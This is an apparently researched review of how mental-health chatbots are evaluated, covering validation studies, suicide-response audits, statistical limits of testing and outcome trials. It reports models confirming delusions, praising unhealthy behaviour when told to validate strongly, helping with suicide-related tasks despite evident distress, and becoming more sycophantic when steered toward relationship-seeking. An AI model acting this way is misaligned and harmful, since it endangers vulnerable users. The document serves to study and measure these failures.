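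Instructing the weaker models to assess distress made them less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional. They confirmed fewer delusions when they first assessed whether the user held one and then wrote themselves guidance on how to reply. But OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of ordinary ones.

Since the users were simulated, nobody felt comforted or got worse, and the study tested only the chatbot's part in the process. An evaluator could look for the whole process in consenting users' transcripts and follow-up interviews. The chatbot's replies would stay warm while it accepted more of the belief, and the user would grow more certain and see less of anyone who disagreed. Measuring warmth alone would not detect these changes. GPT-5.5 confirmed about as few delusions as Claude Haiku 4.5 but was rated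 less dismissive of users' emotions (0.38 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2), which suggests that coldness isn't the remedy. This comparison is tentative because even trained raters often disagreed about dismissiveness.

### Telling six models to be more supportive

If agreement causes the harm, a developer may hope to make a chatbot warmer without making it agree more. Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested how far that is possible in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*. They wrote 80 messages with the help of an AI model, 20 each on academic and work stress, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use. In each message, a user described an unhealthy behaviour and wanted the chatbot to side with it.

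Six models answered every message under three levels of instruction. The first level gave no instruction. The second told the models to be supportive, empathetic and friendly. The third told them to make the user feel deeply understood and accepted, and to validate the user's feelings strongly. Another AI model scored the resulting 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on six points. The researchers scored 144 of the replies themselves, and their scores agreed reasonably well with the model's.

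| Average score, 0 to 2 | No instruction | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the user's feelings | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive ways to cope | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Avoids endorsing or enabling harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

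The supportive instruction made replies more empathetic, and average safety (the last four rows) did not fall significantly. The strongly validating instruction added no further empathy, but it cut average safety by a quarter, from 1.38 to 1.04. Suggestions to seek help fell the most. One simulated student had cancelled plans with friends and was rewriting an assignment for the tenth time at three in the morning. Under the strongly validating instruction, most models praised the student's commitment and polished the work. Other replies included a brief warning but still helped with the harmful plan.

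Safety fell in all four domains, especially for loneliness and substance use, but not in all six models. Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-Chat-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B became much less safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe as before. If those two did not change at all, the other four must have lost about 0.6 points on average compared with no instruction, more than the overall fall of 0.4. The average therefore understates the danger for some products and implies a danger for others that barely changed. Companies replace their models so often that the ranking may already be out of date, which is a reason to repeat the test on each new version.

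The experiment used only one wording for each level and a single message per conversation. It had no real users, so it can't show that people would feel safer at the third level. The lack of a significant difference between the first two levels also doesn't prove that friendliness is harmless, since models given the supportive instruction made slightly fewer suggestions to seek help. But every model answered the same messages at every level, so the instruction very likely caused the drop in safety. An evaluator can run the same check by raising a product's warmth in steps and noting where safety starts to drop.

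### Confiding in a chatbot, and in whom else

Even if a chatbot's replies are sound, a user who confides in it may feel less need to tell a friend or a therapist who could act. She may then seem to be coping, so the people around her don't think to stay with her or call a doctor.

The woman in NPR's account was Sophie Rottenberg, who died in February 2025. In RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, her mother, Laura Reiley, describes her as outgoing and open, someone everyone felt they knew. Sophie used ChatGPT with a ready-made prompt from Reddit that told it to act as a therapist and keep what she said confidential. Her family learned of the conversations about six months after her death, when her best friend looked through her laptop.

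Reiley argues that the chatbot catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide prevention and once hid her own suicidal thoughts, replies in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) that it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy. She cites one study in which 39% of young Australians with suicidal thoughts had not told their therapist, and another in which 48% of US adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or physician. She also notes that, by Reiley's account, ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to make a safety plan, seek professional help and confide in people she loved.

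Freedenthal's figures show that silence is common without AI, but not whether AI makes it more common. The prompt is also ambiguous, because Rottenberg may already have decided to tell nobody, or she may have found it easier to keep her secret because the AI answered her.

A chatbot replaces a human confidant only when the user would otherwise have told a person, so counting users who have told nobody else doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose 60 out of 100 people who disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot have told no one else. If 55 of them would have kept silent anyway, the chatbot displaced five human conversations, but if only 30 would have, it displaced 30. To find out, an evaluator could randomly assign some users to a version that asks who else knows and offers to help them plan what to say. Two weeks later, the evaluator would ask all users whether they had told a person.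 If a higher share of the assigned group had, that would mean some users' silence had depended on how the chatbot responded.

The same sense of safety can also lead to help. A user who expects no judgement may say something for the first time, discover that they can say it, and then tell someone who can act. The first step has experimental support. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people take a health interview with an animated character on a screen, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a person was. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing and less concern about making a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers judged them more willing to disclose.

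Disclosing to a machine may bring some relief as well. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people chat with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person, though it was always a person. Talking about emotions helped people about equally whichever they believed. Neither experiment studied people in a suicidal crisis or tested whether participants later confided in anyone else. Most of the benefit depends on this last step, which remains unproven.

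Greater disclosure can make a safer product look more dangerous. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each have 1,000 users, 100 of whom have suicidal thoughts. If 30 of them mention it to the first version and 60 to the second, the second version's transcripts will show twice as many suicidal users, even though the actual number is the same. An evaluator who compares versions by counting alarming messages could therefore penalise the one that users trust more. A separate confidential survey asking a random sample of all users about suicidal thoughts would help evaluators tell whether more users are at risk or more are disclosing it.

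### Being asked about suicide

A direct question about suicide can lower a user's rating of a conversation even if it leads her to seek help. Many people also fear that asking could give someone the idea.

*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005) tested that fear with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. The researchers randomly assigned classes to a survey with questions about suicide or to one without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Distress was also similar in the two groups, right after the survey and two days later. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who had been asked seemed less suicidal than those who had not been asked.

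The trial can't exclude a small harm. A rough calculation from its figures gives a range from 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to 2.4 points more, and the true range is probably wider because the trial randomised whole classes. But reviews that combine several studies are reassuring. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) found no significant harm across 13 articles. *What's the harm in asking?* combined eight studies comparing people who had been asked with people who had not, and found no significant effect on distress, self-injury, or suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It still calls for more trials with a low risk of bias.

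Across 18 studies, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts after people had been asked about suicide or seen related material (0.13 standard deviations), and lower odds of suicidal behaviour (odds ratio 0.71). Some of this change might have happened regardless, because the analysis included before-and-after comparisons and people often improve after a bad period. The evidence that asking does no harm is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it helps.

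These studies also qualify the idea that the question is painful. On average, being asked did not make the New York students more distressed, although it may have distressed some of them. In most of this research, someone was ready to respond to a worrying survey or interview answer. A chatbot that handles the answer badly, or moves straight to a stock referral, could do worse.

A company can test its own chatbot by randomly varying how it asks about suicide when a user hints at it, while keeping the same crisis safeguards for everyone. Suppose a more direct question lowers conversation ratings, but more users disclose danger and accept help, and they are no more suicidal at follow-up. The lower ratings are then no reason to remove the question. If ratings fall and users leave without answering, the company should change the wording or timing and test again.

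## Checking a chatbot's replies against clinical standards

A developer can check whether a chatbot asks about suicide, and how it responds to the answer, before any distressed user talks to it. The usual method is a response audit, which scores the chatbot's replies rather than outcomes for users.

### How to build an audit

No universal rule sets out what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal, so VERA-MH, the audit that Bentley and colleagues checked against clinicians, uses a standard drawn from research, clinical guidelines and outside advice. The standard has five parts. The chatbot should notice signs of risk, ask about them directly, guide the user to human care, support the user without reinforcing suicidal thinking, and stay within the limits of an AI. For each part, a scorer rates the conversation as best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm.

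People can reasonably disagree about such rules. Some older tests count a refusal as the safe reply, but *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws when a user mentions suicide may leave them feeling abandoned and less willing to seek help. Who is consulted also matters. *K-Bench* (2026), another audit, had a ten-person panel that included former patients as well as clinicians and AI developers.

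The designers then need test conversations. In the current version of VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an AI model plays 100 invented users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk and 30 at low risk. The other ten are at no risk, so the audit can also catch false alarms. Each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the designers told them to write more like real people and to end the conversation once the chatbot had nothing more to offer.

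A second AI model scores the conversations by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. For each part of the standard, it checks for the most serious failures first and moves to the next part as soon as it finds one. A developer can therefore see exactly what went wrong, but a single disputed answer can move a rating from best to worst. When clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm (63 of 229 disagreements).

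In a safety test, the evaluator needs to know how many dangerous replies the scorer misses, even if it agrees well with clinicians overall. The clinicians' consensus included 106 ratings of high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 of them (77%) and GPT-5.2 caught 90 (85%), with the other two scorers in between. All six clinicians worked for the same company and had trained together, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less often.

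Finally, VERA-MH reports the share of conversations with each rating, and the evaluator has to decide what results count as a pass. A single average is a poor basis for that decision because warm wording in 20 conversations can offset a missing helpline number in the one where the user urgently needed it. Before running the test, the evaluator can set a separate limit on how often each type of serious failure can occur, and a minimum score for everything else.

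### Four designs and their makers

Three of the four audits below come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Everyone who wrote the VERA-MH validation study works for Spring Health and holds equity in its parent company. Spring Health provides mental health care, so it could gain from a standard that sends chatbot users to human care.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) comes from people who work or worked for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Meta bought about 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places on the benchmark. Mpathic, a Seattle start-up, made the mPACT benchmark. According to GeekWire, the start-up helps AI companies stress-test their models, so it benefits when tests find gaps.

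Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, introduced the fourth audit, MH-Disclosure. They all work at Boston University.

| Audit | The user's side | Length | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | An AI model plays 100 invented users | Up to 30 turns | Five ratings, the same for every conversation |
| DistressBench | Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 fixed scripts | One message, or three to five | The share of criteria that clinicians set for that conversation |
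| mPACT (suicide part) | 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays | 10 to 15 turns | Whether the chatbot detects, interprets and responds to risk |
| MH-Disclosure | Researchers reworded questionnaire items into 840 prompts | One message, sometimes with added context | Whether the chatbot refers the user, and to whom |

Like a real user, a simulated user can react to a poor reply, but it may behave unrealistically. Fixed scripts give every model the same test, but the user's second message stays the same however the model replied to the first.

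### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Models are much better at detecting distress than at responding to it. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians rated GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They faulted the chatbot for overlooking signs of risk in only four of 270 ratings (1.5%), but in 144 (53.3%) they faulted it for not establishing whether the user was suicidal or in danger. Human counsellors left out this question about as often in the American calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored.

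DistressBench found a similar gap in 25 newer models. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each final reply met each criterion. Weighted by importance, the median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, but 70.3% of those on guiding users to suitable resources and 46.0% of those on practical steps to calm the situation.

When models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one resource step in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that the chatbot suggested some route to human help in 94.5%, though often a generic one where clinicians had wanted a particular service or safety step. It suggested no route in only 5.5%, which corresponds to about 2% of all conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis. Some of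 the other failures occurred because only the final reply is scored. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had suggested a route earlier but didn't repeat it at the end.

| Model | DistressBench score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 88.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 68.9% |
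| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 41.2% |

Replies that clinicians had edited or written themselves scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria and the models could not.

The length of its replies seems to explain Meta's lead better than a biased scorer does. One of the three scoring models was Meta's, but the top five stayed the same when three models from other companies did the scoring. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After a rough adjustment for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh place and GPT-5.6 Terra came first. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but 747 words is a lot for somebody in crisis to read. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for offering help in an overwhelming way, so the two audits could rank the same reply differently.

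Small differences in score are often meaningless. In DistressBench, only 11 of the 24 gaps between models ranked next to each other were statistically significant. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that the leading ones were statistically tied.

The other company audits had similar results. Rein and colleagues cite a VERA-MH test of ten general-purpose models in which none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in mPACT's suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harm. GeekWire adds that leading models still fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. Because three separate tests agree, a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the results. But all three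 reward referrals, so they can't show whether referrals help.

Lack of ability doesn't fully explain why models miss criteria. Rein and colleagues showed each of 21 models one of its own replies beside a reply that met a criterion its own had missed. In cases accounting for about 85% of the lost credit, the model didn't prefer the reply that met the criterion when asked which was better, but could identify it once told the criterion. Models often defended leaving out resources as the right decision. Some of those defences may be correct, but only evidence about users could show which.

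### Referrals at four levels of severity

MH-Disclosure tests whether a chatbot's referrals depend on how severe the user's symptoms are. Benson and colleagues took 42 symptoms from standard depression and anxiety questionnaires and wrote five versions of each at each of four severity levels, for a total of 840 prompts. In the insomnia prompts, the user sleeps well at the lowest level and lies awake for long stretches of the night at the highest. Guidelines on mental health first aid, which teach ordinary people to help a friend, suggest referring people more often as their symptoms become more severe or last longer.

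All eight models tested referred users much more often when there was any symptom than when there was none, but they differed widely in how they responded to increasing severity. If a model refers users barely more often for a constant struggle than for a bad week, it is responding to the topic rather than to the user's need. Emotional symptoms such as sadness led to more referrals to helplines and mental health professionals, while physical symptoms such as dizziness led to more referrals to general healthcare.

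Telling a model to play a fictional character cut referrals substantially. Many users talk to characters, and an evaluator who tests only the plain chatbot would miss this effect.

Benson and colleagues don't treat a higher referral rate as a better result. A chatbot that referred every user to a helpline, including those who had mentioned one poor night's sleep, would have a 100% referral rate but be of little use.

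### Indirect signs and long conversations

Indirect signs of suicide risk, unlike explicit statements, don't mention the risk. A woman who asks for help with a letter giving her dog to her sister may be moving abroad, or she may not expect to be alive next month. Most people who send that request are in no danger, so asking all of them about suicide would mostly raise false alarms. A chatbot has to use the rest of the conversation to judge when to ask.

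Models often fail to respond to a user's distress when they have a task to complete. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still helped with creative writing and other tasks related to suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. In mPACT, too, models handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. They also did less well with eating disorders, which users may present as dieting or discipline.

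Audits are also less reliable when users are guarded or not in imminent danger. Bentley and colleagues' automated scorer agreed less closely with clinicians in these cases. The simulated users were often not as guarded or as open as instructed, and clinicians' ratings of their disclosure matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Evaluators who want to test how a chatbot responds to guarded users should therefore have people check that the simulated users are guarded.

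A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its replies don't get worse over time. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such reply is about 3% over three replies and 33% over 40. In practice the replies aren't independent, because each builds on what came before, as in the conversations about delusions that Aquilina and colleagues simulated.

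DistressBench's longer conversations, nearly all of which had only three user messages, scored 68.5% on average, compared with 74.2% for single messages. The criteria for the longer conversations may have been harder to meet. Scale AI also had testers try to provoke one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often agreeing with a user in crisis. Ordinary users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail, so 18 in 20 is not an estimate of how often they would see such replies.

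Finding where a long conversation went wrong is even harder. When three clinicians rated each reply separately as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, their agreement was barely above chance (0.03, where 1 is perfect), and Rein and colleagues dropped the measure.

### What 20,000 real conversations revealed

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, compared published tests with real use of Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. The team first ran four sets of test prompts on Ash and six general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the sets, so those tests can no longer distinguish between good models.

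The team then took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of those, and the three failures involved self-injury without a confirmed suicide risk.

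Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. The 800 conversations include many in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate was 3.75%, or three in 80. These cases were probably harder than the ones the classifier caught, so neither figure is the failure rate for all users at risk.

The real conversations contained language that test writers probably wouldn't invent. One user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't react. In one of the three failures, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation just before the session ended. Evaluators can turn such cases into new test prompts, with users' consent and the details changed, but other users will have different codes.

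An audit can also test something other than the product people use. VERA-MH scores only the model's text, not pop-ups or alerts to staff, so it may underrate a product that has these protections. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned no text in 7.5% of runs. This happened in 39 of 114 runs with an increasingly agitated user, but in only one of 120 runs about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have passed every empty reply. The filter that blocked these replies may belong to the service through which Scale AI reached the model, so people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

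### How many failures a clean test can hide

Suppose a chatbot completes 3,000 independent test conversations without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For n = 3,000, p is about one in 1,000. If each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week had one such conversation, up to 1,200 could get a seriously bad reply.

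| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible rate | People affected out of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 18,000 |
| 718 | 0.42% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 12 |

The first two rows match the recommended size of a VERA-MH run and the size of DistressBench. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero.

The calculation assumes the conversations are independent. If an evaluator gets 3,000 conversations by running 100 invented users 30 times each, and failures depend mostly on the type of user, those conversations provide little more information than 100 would. The limit could then be close to 3%, or 36,000 people.

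It also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which conversations with invented users never are. Deliberately difficult tests make the limit too pessimistic, and tests without private codes or 40-message conversations make it too optimistic. The limit also applies only if the chatbot stays the same after the test, and companies often update their models.

Finally, the limit holds only if the scorer catches every failure. If it catches 80%, about what the VERA-MH scorers managed, the limit rises to one in 800, or 1,500 people. If users come back, the number of bad replies grows with the number of conversations.

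A limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of conversation sampled. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 random Ash conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. The clinicians found no missed cases, which puts the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among the users who needed help, because a system that failed that often would still handle all six correctly about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To get a useful limit for those users, an evaluator has to sample many more conversations that involve risk.

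### From a high score to less harm

An audit can show that a new version no longer gives the bad replies testers already know about, and it is easy enough to repeat with every update. Lalwani and Salam made models less safe by telling them to be more validating, and an audit would catch that loss of safety before any user was exposed to it.

It is less certain whether a higher score means a better reply overall. In DistressBench, clinicians judged that replies they would have sent to the user met 66.5% of the criteria and replies they would not have sent met 58.2%. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies to send.

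The link to user outcomes is weaker still, because none of these audits measured outcomes. In one of the three Ash conversations counted as failures, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, but it didn't provide crisis resources. The user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone. That comment doesn't prove the omission was harmless, since the user might have needed a helpline the following night, but the audit would have counted the conversation as a failure in either case.

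An audit score, like felt safety, is therefore a surrogate measure. A company would need the same kind of repeated randomised comparisons before it could treat a better score as evidence of harm reduction.

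## Measuring what happens to chatbot users afterwards

In a few trials, researchers have asked the same people what they thought of a chatbot and how they were doing days or weeks later. None of these trials measured felt safety itself. The closest measures were comfort in sharing personal thoughts, the expectation of being judged, and the working alliance with the chatbot.

### Advice that people followed

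*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, to nine groups. Each person had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth chatted about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

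At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chats about topics such as gardening also produced suggestions. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems reported following the advice.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. By follow-up the difference had disappeared (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than people who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both take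 advice and feel better, whatever the advice is about.

Roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up. Without the hobby group, a critic could have blamed the chatbot's personal advice for all of these cases.

Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It also tested a safer product than the one people used outside the trial, because a second AI model checked each reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

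### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

People who gamble or use drugs can enjoy it less and less but find it harder to give up. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the urge to continue "wanting". Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the same thing happens with chatbots that act like friends.

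Two trials included 3,534 UK adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 (90%) reached the end. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

The researchers needed versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector instead of written instructions, because users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the numbers a model computes at one of its layers as it processes text. The team collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They used these to train a vector for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting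 it made detached replies more likely. Multiplying it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and spoke of its own experiences.

The researchers simulated conversations in which users asked for a different style halfway through. Models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

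To measure liking, the study had participants rate how likeable and engaging they found the model after each conversation. To measure wanting, it had them rate each week how sad they were that the conversations had finished, and at the end how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the detached ones.

| Measure | What it captures | Difference |
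|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, average over the month | Liking | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful the AI was | Usefulness | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | Wanting | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | Wanting | +5.8 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | Closest to felt safety | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | Outcome | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
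| Social health after four weeks | Outcome | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Liking and wanting also diverged over time. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the detached ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of that growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on.

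A company that chooses between models by asking people to rate one conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will like the warmer model later, and would not learn whether they will find it harder to leave.

The behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence from ratings. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. But on average, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were not significantly more likely to do so.

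Kirk and colleagues also classified 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. This isn't a rate of addiction, since wanting and liking can each rise or fall, and some people will land in this group through small or random changes. Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a detached one, one additional person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking version was also used for emotional conversations, there was one additional person for every 11.

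The study also assigned topics at random, with half the participants talking about their emotions and personal lives and half debating UK policy. The emotional conversations made people more comfortable sharing personal thoughts (by 6.7 points) and more reliant on the AI (by 8.6), but left them with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than those who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). They were doing about as well as people who had only had one session, so the daily conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful, though this comparison wasn't randomised.

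These two randomised comparisons are among those an evaluator would need to validate comfort as a surrogate measure, and greater comfort did not come with better health in either. They are strong evidence against a sizeable average benefit in the general population over a month, but weaker evidence about warmth on its own, because steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic. Sycophancy on a standard test rose from 36.9% at the strongest detached setting to 88.6% at the strongest relationship-seeking one, though both settings were slightly beyond the range used in the trials.

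### Whom people want to talk to next

A company that surveys its own users is mostly asking people who chose to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, show how much this can matter. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice. Each pair exchanged messages for five minutes, and everyone knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

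People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but didn't rate the conversation as more empathetic or enjoyable. But a separate model graded the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference apparently came from the users. Ratings from willing users may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot feels to someone who turns to it because nobody else is awake.

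The experiments also measured how judgemental people considered humans and AIs to be, which is close to felt safety. Before the conversation, people expected a human to be more judgemental than an AI. Those who then talked to a human found humans less judgemental than they had expected, and this change was more than twice as large as the change for the AI. Humans had more room to improve, but the result suggests that some of the AI's advantage in felt safety comes from a fear of other people that a short conversation can reduce.

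People became more likely to choose the kind of partner they had just talked to. After talking to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. More people dropped out of the human conversations or had technical trouble with them, which could have distorted the comparison. Including people with faulty conversations changed the results little.

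Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on the 28-day trial. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about assigned personal topics, assigned non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end of the trial, they answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and with a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
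|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

At the end, most people still wanted a human, and many would have chosen both. But the shift was large for a month of short conversations, and people who had discussed non-personal topics showed little sign of it.

Of 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed 981 (39%), mainly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. At the start, people in the personal group were already 11 points more likely to choose an AI than those in the non-personal group, a gap that would rarely happen by chance with about 330 people in each. The exclusions may have left different kinds of people in the groups. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but this can't remove every difference between the groups.

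The trial recorded what people said they would do but not whom they talked to, so it can't show whether the chatbot replaced human confidants.

### Trials that found a benefit

The best-known positive result comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group at four and eight weeks.

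Users also liked Therabot. They spent an average of just over six hours with it, and their alliance score of 3.59 was comparable to those of outpatients with human therapists. In this case, using a chatbot that people trusted was associated with better outcomes than waiting.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlights a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms among users of the chatbot Therabot. That figure compares users with how they were at the start, so it includes any improvement they would have made on the waiting list. If people on the list had improved by 20%, the chatbot would account for only 31 of the 51 points. The waiting list is also an imperfect comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help until their turn comes. The trial also can't separate the effect of Therabot's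 therapy from that of daily attention.

A more demanding test came in April 2026. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial with distressed university students. Those who used a conversational AI had lower anxiety at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more and improved more as a result, though students who were already recovering may have liked the chatbot more. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the investigators think such tools are best used for early help or alongside other care.

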